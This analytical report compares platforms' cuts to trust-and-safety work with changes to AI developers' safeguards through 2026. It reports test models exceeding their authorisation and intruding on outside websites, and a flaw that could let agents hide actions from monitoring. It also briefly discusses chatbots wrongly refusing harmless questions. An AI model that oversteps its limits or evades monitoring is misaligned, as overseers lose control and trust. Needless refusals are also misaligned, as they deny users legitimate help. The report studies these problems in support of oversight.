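The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess each year how their services could spread illegal content or cause certain other harms, and then to reduce those risks. The Act lists moderation resources among the measures for doing this, but it does not set a minimum number of moderators. Platforms must also publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language and give qualified researchers access to public data. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

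A platform can therefore legally dismiss moderators if it still keeps the risks under control. To punish it, the European Commission would have to show that the remaining safeguards were inadequate. That is difficult when the platform's reports don't measure how much abuse it misses.

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 also requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and to use proportionate systems against it. The regulator, Ofcom, recommends in its code of practice that large services give their moderators training and enough resources to meet the company's own performance targets. This recommendation comes closer to a staffing rule, but a company with modest targets can meet them with fewer staff. Fines under the Act can reach 10% of worldwide revenue.

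Australia's reporting notices only require a company to describe its safeguards, so a company that admits it dismissed most of its safety engineers has still complied.

The table lists the main Australian and EU decisions on how X and Meta treat their users and the information they owe to outsiders.

| Date | Regulator and company | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | eSafety, X | Penalty of A$610,500 | Blank, incomplete or inaccurate answers about child abuse material |
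| January 2024 | eSafety, X | Formal notice of non-compliance | 14 answers about online hate that were incorrect, significantly incomplete or irrelevant |
| April 2025 | European Commission, Meta | Fine of €200 million under a separate competition law | Making users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising |
| October 2025 | European Commission, Meta | Preliminary findings | Obstacles to reporting illegal content and appealing decisions, and poor data access for researchers |
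| December 2025 | European Commission, X | Fine of €120 million | Misleading blue ticks, an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and restrictions on researchers |

None of these decisions was a penalty for staff cuts. However, the preliminary findings against Meta concern user reporting, an important safeguard because Meta said in January 2025 that it would rely more on user reports for milder violations. If reporting is difficult, Meta will miss more of the abuse that its software no longer scans for.

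X did not pay the Australian penalty. It challenged eSafety in court in November 2023, and eSafety began its own case against X the following month. Google had also failed to properly answer some questions about child abuse material, but eSafety gave it only a formal warning because it considered X's failure more serious. eSafety took X's late answers into account and did not fine it over the notice about online hate, which had revealed the loss of X's engineers.

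The European case took two years and ended in the first fine under the Digital Services Act (Thubron, 2025, *Musk goes full Musk after X gets hit*). The Commission found that X had kept the look of Twitter's old verification scheme while giving the tick to anonymous paying subscribers. X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application, according to Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. The Commission addressed its decision to Musk personally as well as to his companies because he controlled them.

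The EU's late-2025 fine on X was about $140 million, less than a quarter of the advertising revenue X lost in 2024. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio still called it an attack on American technology platforms and the American people. On 15 July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan to correct the violations, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

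The layoffs did lead directly to one large expense. SpaceX's reported restructuring charges rose by $274 million in 2025, mainly because of a settlement with former Twitter employees over the 2022 cuts. The increase alone was about twice the EU fine, but the settlement compensated people for losing their jobs and did not restore the work they had done.

Investigations into sexual images made with xAI's Grok may be more costly. SpaceX warned investors that they could lead to loss of access to some markets, Satter, Wang and Dastin reported. Companies have to disclose even unlikely risks before selling shares, so the warning doesn't mean SpaceX expects this to happen.

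### How researchers lost access

Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, which brought together about 100 independent civil rights, child safety and other groups, was the first outside check to be eliminated. Twitter disbanded it by email in December 2022, less than an hour before a scheduled meeting.

In February 2023, Twitter announced the end of free access to its application programming interface (API), which researchers' software used to collect posts in bulk. This interrupted the longest study of hate speech on the service, by Hickey and colleagues. Until December 2022, they had sampled ordinary posts from five random five-minute periods a day as a baseline for comparison. For 2023, they had only one five-minute period a day.

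To compare the two years fairly, the researchers had to discard 80% of their 2022 baseline posts as well. That shrank the full baseline sample from 17 million posts to about 4.7 million. They also left December 2022 out of the baseline because the data were incomplete. It was the first full month after the mass layoffs and the start of the amnesty for suspended accounts.

Millions of posts are still plenty for estimating how active Twitter was overall. The smaller sample is a bigger problem for finding coordinated accounts. To link two accounts that post the same hashtags at different times, researchers need to catch a relevant post from each of them. With a fifth of the sampling time, the chance of catching any one post falls to a fifth, so the chance of catching both falls to:

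1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25

The study may therefore have missed many networks that it would have found with the original 25 minutes a day.

Researchers could pay for data instead, but few could afford much. In 2023, Twitter introduced a $5,000-a-month subscription that let an account collect a million posts each month. At that price, the original 17 million baseline posts would have cost $85,000 and taken 17 months to collect. X also had a commercial reason to stop giving data away. Its revenue from data licensing rose by $90 million in 2024 and $88 million in 2025, according to SpaceX.

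Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Journalists and researchers had used it to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, has some data that CrowdTangle lacked, including view counts. But Meta restricted it to approved researchers at academic and non-profit institutions, so most news organisations lost access.

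The Stanford Internet Observatory shrank in the same year. Lawsuits and a congressional investigation over its work on election misinformation had cost the university millions of dollars in legal fees. By June 2024, its founding director had left and Stanford had not renewed the contracts of several staff, including Renée DiResta, a co-author of the child safety investigation. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the Observatory and said that its child safety work would continue.

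With fewer researchers, regulators also have less evidence. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) reports that the European Commission used several sets of evidence from civil society groups in its case against X. The Commission then declined to publish its decision, arguing in part that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. The public can read it only because a US House committee that opposes the EU's rules released it in January 2026.

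### What the platforms rebuilt

Twitter repaired its tool for detecting known child abuse images in May 2023, after Stanford researchers prompted it to. This is the clearest case of outside pressure restoring a safeguard, but the researchers then lost the data access they needed to check that the repair lasted. X's agreement with the European Commission could eventually restore some of that access, because the Commission fined X partly for its restrictions on researchers.

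X also announced some rehiring. In January 2024, it said it would open a trust and safety centre in Austin, Texas, and hire 100 full-time moderators to focus on child sexual exploitation. The announcement came days before its chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, had to testify to the US Senate on that subject alongside Zuckerberg and three other technology executives. The timing suggests that X wanted something to show the senators.

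Even if X filled all 100 jobs, it would replace only about 8% of the 1,213 trust-and-safety staff it had lost by May 2023. The new hires would also be moderators, while X had made its deepest cuts to engineers and policy staff. X's EU reports show that its total number of moderators kept falling anyway.

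## Whether AI developers have loosened their safeguards in the same way

AI developers have loosened some safeguards since 2023 and tightened others. Several dissolved safety teams but mostly reassigned the staff, whereas Twitter dismissed most of its safety engineers and policy staff. OpenAI and Anthropic also rewrote their safety frameworks so that their precautions depend partly on what rivals do. In the second half of 2026, though, both companies paused training and held back new models.

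### Safety teams closed and reassigned

In March 2023, Microsoft cut its Ethics and Society team during company-wide layoffs. Former members said the team had helped product developers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. Platformer reported that the team had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of its members elsewhere. Microsoft told Duffy that it still had "hundreds of people working on these issues", some of them in newer teams that had grown. Microsoft did not give an earlier figure for comparison, and neither did Meta when it said it had 40,000 safety workers.

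Jevin West of the University of Washington told Duffy that companies racing to build AI probably didn't want such teams slowing them down. If he was right, their motive differed from Musk's at Twitter.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. According to The Information, most of the team joined the group building Meta's generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure.

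OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety staff. In July 2023, it announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". The remaining researchers joined other teams. That October, OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced the closure as he left, and his colleagues moved elsewhere in the company.

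In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, left the company. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The reported reason was "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

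OpenAI denied disbanding its AI risk team. A spokesperson said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Both accounts have senior staff in charge of separate risks, and Constantin pointed out in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) that nobody appears to have lost a job. The dispute is over whether this arrangement still amounts to one team.

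Unlike Twitter's cuts, reassignment keeps expertise inside the company. When Twitter's image-matching tool failed in 2023, outsiders struggled to find anyone at the company to tell. But a safety team needs enough independence to delay a product, and delaying one is harder for someone whose manager wants to ship it. Dividing the work by subject could also leave nobody responsible for a danger that spans two subjects. On the other hand, safety staff who work alongside researchers may notice a problem while a model is still in training, when it is easier to fix.

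No AI developer appears to have published a breakdown of its safety staff like the one X Corp. gave eSafety. These companies were also growing quickly, so one could close a safety team and still employ more safety staff than the year before. The closures show that safety teams at AI developers are unstable, but not whether their total safety effort shrank.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

A developer can loosen its safety framework without changing its staffing. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers three areas of capability that could cause severe harm, including biology and chemistry. Under its most disputed addition, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

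OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions. Before using the clause, the company would:

- confirm that the risk landscape had really changed,
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly,
- assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

OpenAI presented the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". This reasoning has some logic. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unguarded model, a strict filter on OpenAI's model prevents less harm but still gets in the way of legitimate users.

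The same logic makes the third condition weak. Once a dangerous model is available elsewhere, almost any further release can look like a small addition to the overall risk, so the condition is easiest to meet in the situation the clause is meant for. OpenAI would also make that judgement itself. The requirement to announce an adjustment is more useful, because outsiders could then see that the company had loosened its safeguards and ask why.

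According to Fortune (2025), critics also objected that OpenAI had made it optional to test whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. OpenAI planned to handle that risk through its terms of service. This change is the closest parallel to the platforms' retreat from misinformation rules, although it affected what OpenAI tests before release and not necessarily what it lets users do.

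The new framework was stricter in one respect, because OpenAI said it would publish Safeguards Reports describing its protections and how well they work, in addition to its existing reports on what each model can do.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for hacking ability. A rewrite can loosen or tighten safeguards, so it doesn't count as a tightening by itself.

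### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026. Until then, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had pledged to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The pledge did not depend on what competitors did.

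Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. An appendix lists when Anthropic would still delay a "highly capable" model, defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

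| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds them |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
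| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the others and does not appear in the appendix. It describes a close race against a careless rival, when commercial pressure to cut corners would be strongest.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

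In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons. First, its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might find it impossible to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that the strictest level of protection against model theft is "currently not possible".

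Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it rejected this because doing so would have undermined the policy's spirit. An openly weaker promise is better than one that only sounds strict. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and the old version applied even then. Under the new one, Anthropic judges for itself whether it is in the lead and whether its competitors are careful enough.

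Version 3.0 also adds safeguards. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than "hard commitments". If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The company also kept the protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers, that it had activated in May 2025.

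The changes therefore gave outsiders more information about Anthropic's decisions but put fewer limits on what it could decide. The framework is also easy to edit, and Anthropic issued four more versions between April and 8 July 2026, according to the changelog in a later edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

### Shorter testing at OpenAI

Shortly before OpenAI published its 2025 framework, reports emerged that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers sometimes had only days to examine a model, compared with months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

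A small calculation with invented numbers shows why time matters. Suppose testers have a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw on any day. The chance that they find it is:

- in 7 days: 1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%
- in 60 days: 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

More testers or better software would raise the daily chance of finding a problem. At 35% a day, a week would be enough to reach 95%. OpenAI's framework does rely on automated tests alongside in-depth reviews, but automation mainly speeds up the search for problems testers can already describe, and helps less with behaviour nobody has thought to look for. OpenAI's shorter reviews were probably a real loosening, but without results from longer tests on the same models, outsiders can't tell what the shorter reviews missed.

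### The sexualised images made with Grok

xAI is the AI developer with the closest connection to the platform cuts, because Elon Musk controls both it and X. Harlan, Jo and Crockett's estimate of 3 million sexualised images made with Grok in late 2025 also describes a harm that had reached the public, whereas most of the other evidence about AI developers concerns their teams and policies.

Millions of images got through, so xAI's safeguards, from refusals and image checks to account bans, were either missing or too weak to matter. Users could also request the images publicly on X, where Grok posted its replies, so X's own moderation, for which the same owner was responsible, also failed to prevent the harm.

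However, the case does not show that xAI loosened its safeguards, because xAI may never have had stricter ones. Similarly, Twitter's lack of hate-speech detection in direct messages does not show that it removed a safeguard, since it may never have had one there. Musk didn't found xAI until 2023, so the 2022 layoffs can't have weakened Grok directly, but they may have left X less able to find and remove the images.

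In January 2026, X limited Grok's image tool on its service to paying subscribers, then announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. X made these changes within weeks, which suggests that the earlier gap in safeguards came more from decisions about what the product should allow than from a shortage of engineers, although it isn't clear how well the new restrictions worked.

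### The US government's dispute with Anthropic

Politicians attacked the platforms' moderation with subpoenas and lawsuits. In 2026, the US government used its power as a customer against an AI developer's safeguards. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use the technology for any lawful purpose and said it would not let private vendors dictate its operations.

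On 27 February, after negotiations broke down, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

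Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California called the designation "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly defending its limits, and cited an internal memo that gave the company's contact with the press as the reason for raising its risk level. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority did not dispute the California findings and had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on the company's actions, not its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

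The second ruling could affect safeguards at other companies. The judges relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks. Training a model to refuse is a standard safeguard, so any developer that wants military contracts now has some reason to leave certain refusals out. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had stretched a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to cover potentially every government contractor.

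On 18 November, the government opposed the request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

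Anthropic kept both limits. It could afford to lose the contract, which was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.4% of the $47 billion in annual revenue that ETV Bharat attributed to the company in May. Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and a smaller developer might have given in.

The dispute became public in the same week that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but there is no good evidence that one caused the other. The framework deals with catastrophic risks from very capable models, while the dispute was about what a customer could do with existing ones. Anthropic blamed the political climate for part of the framework change, but it was referring to slow progress on AI safety laws. It loosened the framework but kept its limits on the customer's use of its models, despite serious consequences.

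### The pauses and transfers of 2026

The record changed in the second half of 2026. From July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta reported cases of models under test doing things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, including intruding on outside websites. Most of the measures described below followed such incidents.

OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The main pause lasted two weeks and covered training aimed at deployment, but OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company paused training of its most capable models again in September and resumed on 1 October.

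OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Holding back a finished model is a stronger sign of restraint than a two-week pause, because the company has already paid to develop it and earns nothing from it in the meantime.

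According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had changed several of its protections by November. It trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors all internal uses in which the models operate tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI says the new requirements slow down releases.

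Monitoring is one of the few safeguards with a published figure for computing overhead. Constantin reported that it adds about 20%. OpenAI happened to promise its Superalignment team the same percentage in 2023, but that was a share of only the computing power it had secured by then, and it was for research. The computing power used for monitoring could grow as OpenAI runs more models.

Two outside organisations that study AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, have checked some of this work. On 22 October, they reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. They did their pilot review earlier in the year, so the flaws don't show that the autumn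 changes failed.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers from new features to security, reliability and privacy.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further slowdown. The company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

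Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Anthropic had already moved "dozens" of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and planned to move more than 100 others. These may include some of the 150 product engineers, so adding the figures could count people twice. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it in January if it was not satisfied with its progress.

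*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing or required to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic chose this delay without being required to, so it can end it whenever it likes.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi called the safety standard Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate" and objected that the company still encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself. This criticism concerns whether Anthropic's safeguards are good enough, not whether the company loosened or tightened them in November.

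The delay also tested investors' reaction, because Anthropic had joined the stock market only on 19 November. Amodei called the setbacks in launching models costly, yet the shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). In 2023, investors had bid up Meta's shares while it was cutting staff. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a newly listed company whose value had swung from $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion in under two weeks, but it shows that a safety delay doesn't always bring an immediate fall in the share price.

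### Which layers moved together

The table lists the main changes in order of date. "Reassigned" means that most of the staff stayed at the company.

| Company | Layer | Loosened or tightened | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Safety staff | Loosened: team cut after earlier reassignments | March 2023 | Duffy |
| Meta | Safety staff | Probably loosened: team closed, staff reassigned | November 2023 | The Information |
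| OpenAI | Safety staff | Probably loosened: two teams closed, staff mostly reassigned | May and October 2024 | Leike; Brundage |
| OpenAI | Testing before release | Loosened, according to press reports | Reported April 2025 | The Decoder |
| OpenAI | Safety framework | Loosened by the clause on rivals, tightened by new reports | April 2025 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Classifiers | Tightened | May 2025 | Anthropic |
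| xAI | Model refusals and image checks | Too weak, with no earlier baseline, then tightened | Late 2025 and January 2026 | Harlan and colleagues; X |
| Anthropic | Safety framework | Loosened on pausing, tightened on disclosure | February 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Limits on military use | Kept under government pressure | From February 2026 | Mondaq |
| OpenAI | Safety staff | Disputed: work divided among existing teams | July 2026 | Constantin |
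| OpenAI | Containment and monitoring | Tightened | August to November 2026 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Release decisions | Tightened: GPT-6.1 Astra held back | September 2026 | Reuters |
| Anthropic | Safety staff | Tightened: employees moved to safety work | By November 2026 | Tahiti Infos |
| Anthropic | Training and release | Tightened: start of training delayed, general release paused | November 2026 | Scripps News |

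OpenAI is the clearest case of a developer changing several layers of safeguards together, first loosening them and then tightening them. Between 2024 and spring 2025, it closed two safety teams, reportedly shortened its testing and allowed itself to lower its requirements if a rival did. These changes look like the early stages of a common-cause failure, with competition as a plausible shared cause, but they took about a year and didn't involve mass dismissals. Over a few months from August 2026, OpenAI tightened containment, monitoring and release decisions, even as it divided up the work of its Preparedness team.

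In February 2026, Anthropic weakened one layer of its safeguards, its framework, but kept another, its limits on military use. Later that year, it became more cautious across its layers. At xAI, several layers failed to stop the same images, but there is no record of what they were like before, so nobody can say whether the company had loosened them.

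## What the platform cuts predict for AI developers

The platform cuts suggest that if an AI developer comes under strong pressure to save money or please a government, several of its safeguards will probably weaken, and outsiders will learn the details late. The cuts are a much poorer guide to how likely such pressure is or how much harm would follow.

### The argument in four premises

The argument from precedent has four premises:

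1. One organisation controls nearly every safeguard layer.
2. Safety spending brings in no visible revenue.
3. Pressure over costs or politics therefore reaches all the layers at once.
4. Outsiders learn late what has changed.

The platform cases strongly support the premise about control. At Twitter, one owner changed the staff, the rules and researchers' access to data within months. AI developers are even more centralised in one respect, according to Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, whose author worked on generative AI safety at Meta. Facebook hosts, ranks, recommends and advertises content in separate steps, each with its own safety standard, whereas a chatbot uses one model for the equivalent of all these steps. However, many businesses build products on a developer's model and can add filters that the developer doesn't control.

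The evidence on revenue is moderate. Fortune (2023) reported that AI ethics research teams were among the first that technology companies cut when they sought efficiency. Twitter cut its "ethical AI" team days before its mass layoffs. These cuts suggest that managers saw little financial value in the work, but they don't show that the managers were right.

The claim that pressure reaches all the layers at once is the weakest of the four, because most of the evidence for it comes from Twitter. Meta made its changes over several years and for different reasons. It laid off staff in 2022 and 2023, loosened its main rules in 2025 and began replacing reviewers on a large scale in 2026. Too little is known about Google's safety staffing to support or weaken the claim.

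There is strong evidence that outsiders learn the details of safety cuts late. Twitter's layoffs were news the same day, but the public waited about 14 months for a breakdown by role. Something similar happened in 2025, when X stopped using an outside vendor to detect child abuse material. NBC then found hundreds of posts an hour advertising such material, according to Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025). X said it was switching to its own technology but gave no details.

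### Who has made the comparison

Several people who have worked on platform safety compare AI with social media, but mostly to advise AI developers on building safeguards, not to predict that developers will dismantle them. Antonina Vykhrest worked on safety at TikTok and Rockstar Games before joining the French Center for AI Safety. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025), she argues that adding safety after a launch costs far more than designing it in, and points out that platforms took years to set up a shared database for identifying terrorist content. A Forum AI piece puts the AI industry roughly where social media was in 2010, with safety teams inside the companies but few independent evaluators or agreed standards outside them.

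Zoë Hitzig came closer to predicting a decline when she resigned as a researcher at OpenAI in February 2026. She warned that advertising in ChatGPT could lead OpenAI to repeat social media's mistake of putting engagement first, according to ABC15's *AI safety shake-up*. If advertising became OpenAI's main source of income, the company's incentives would look much more like Meta's.

Critics tend to reject only parts of the comparison. The World Economic Forum (2024) cautions that not all lessons from trust and safety will translate directly to AI safety. Several differences between the two fields could limit which lessons apply.

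### How AI developers differ from platforms

AI developers train some of their safeguards into the model, so nobody has to decide each case. A model that refuses a dangerous request today will refuse it just as often the day after a layoff. Iyer (2024) reports in *Transcript* that Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, calls people "bad at content moderation". If he is right, a company with good software could lose many reviewers without much harm.

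But developers keep releasing new models, and someone has to train each one to refuse harmful requests. If a developer dismissed the staff who do this in January and released its next model in May, users might notice nothing until May. Written rules wouldn't replace those staff. Neumann and Overdorf (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a written policy can't fully control what a model does, so people still need to test it. Developers also have less to fall back on than platforms do if a refusal fails. Platforms can spot some abuse from how quickly users share it, but most chatbot conversations involve only one person. Training therefore delays the effect of losing staff more than it prevents it.

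A stronger objection is that business customers may pay for safety. Advertisers provide at least 90% of social media companies' revenue, according to Motyl and Ellingson, and they can avoid abusive posts by moving their ads. A company that uses a chatbot to serve its customers can't avoid the chatbot's mistakes so easily. Air Canada, for example, argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity and lost the tribunal case.

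AI developers may be liable too. US law generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what users post, but legal experts largely agree that it won't protect chatbots' answers in the same way, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025). The mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued Character.AI over his relationship with its chatbot. A federal judge treated the chatbot's output as a product and declined to treat it as protected speech. The parties settled in early 2026, so higher courts have yet to decide the question.

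Customers and lawsuits therefore give AI developers some financial reason to keep safeguards, but customers mostly pay for safeguards that protect themselves. A bank gains little from a classifier that stops strangers from designing a pathogen, and it loses something when the classifier blocks one of its own harmless requests. The Pentagon, also a customer, wanted fewer restrictions on Claude. Protections against data leaks and offensive answers should therefore be more likely to survive budget cuts than protections for people who aren't customers.

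The worst harms from AI may also be rare and severe, and a rise of about 50% in hateful posts on Twitter tells us almost nothing about their size. Suppose that 20 people a year make a serious attempt to build a weapon with a model's help, and the safeguards miss one attempt in 1,000. Then a cut triples the miss rate. With these invented numbers, the expected successes per year are:

- Before: 20 × 0.001 = 0.02
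- After: 20 × 0.003 = 0.06

The chance of a year without a success falls only from about 98% to 94%. Even over ten years, the developer with weakened safeguards would have a 55% chance of avoiding one. Outsiders therefore can't judge these safeguards by waiting for a disaster and have to test them directly. The better comparison is with Twitter's tool for detecting known child abuse images, which failed even though the company had never relaxed its ban on them. That case supports predicting that failures will go unnoticed, but not predicting how many people an AI failure would hurt.

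Another objection is that Musk was an unusual owner. He had strong views on moderation and made himself Twitter's only director. Few AI developers are run like that, apart from his own company, xAI. But Meta, which had no new owner and was still very profitable, also cut staff and later loosened its rules. In Platformer's view, Musk's example inspired Zuckerberg to follow "in a smaller, more cautious way". Meta is therefore a better guide to what most AI developers would do under pressure, and its example suggests slower, partial changes rather than the loss of four-fifths of a developer's safety engineers in seven months.

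AI companies were also growing while the platforms shrank, which probably helps explain why the AI companies mostly reassigned safety staff instead of dismissing them. But a growing company can weaken its safeguards by hiring too slowly. If its safety staff doubles while use of its models grows tenfold, each employee has five times as much use to cover. *Generative AI regulation can learn from social media regulation* (2024) noted that generative AI companies had no safety teams on the scale of the platforms', partly because the companies were much smaller and younger. Growing companies can also face pressure to control costs. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, Sam Altman asked OpenAI's employees to cut back on "side quests" as the company prepared to sell shares.

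Finally, some critics think that less moderation was an improvement, in which case the precedent isn't a warning. They have a good case on some rules, since platforms removed a lot of legitimate speech. A chatbot that refuses harmless questions about medicine or computer security makes the same kind of mistake. Forum AI argues that the industry spent 15 years asking whether each post should stay up, when it should have asked what people want to see. It favours judging a chatbot's answers by whether qualified experts would find them reasonable.

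That standard would require more expert work, however. A useful way to test whether looser safeguards are an improvement is to check that wrongful refusals fall without the model answering more dangerous requests. Meta can't show the equivalent for violent content on Facebook, where wrongful removals fell but views of violations rose. Few people who want freer speech also want platforms to miss known child abuse images.

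### Six predictions that could fail

The predictions in this table apply to an AI developer that lays off at least a tenth of its workforce, comes under new control or loses a large part of its revenue. The time limits and percentages are rough judgements based on what happened at the platforms.

| Prediction | Indicator | The prediction fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and policy staff go before front-line reviewers | Share of each group lost after one year | Reviewers lose an equal or larger share |
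| Rules loosen within six months | Dated versions of the usage policy and safety framework | No important rule becomes looser |
| Outside access narrows within a year | Number of outside testers, and how long they get with each model | Neither falls |
| Measured misuse rises by 10% to 100%, and the company disputes the finding | Share of a fixed set of forbidden requests that the models answer | The change is outside that range, or the company accepts the finding |
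| Protections for customers outlast protections for other people | Staffing and test results for each kind of protection | Protections for customers decline as much or more |
| Repairs follow legal or customer pressure | Lawsuits, official demands and customer complaints in the three months before each repair | Most repairs come without such pressure |

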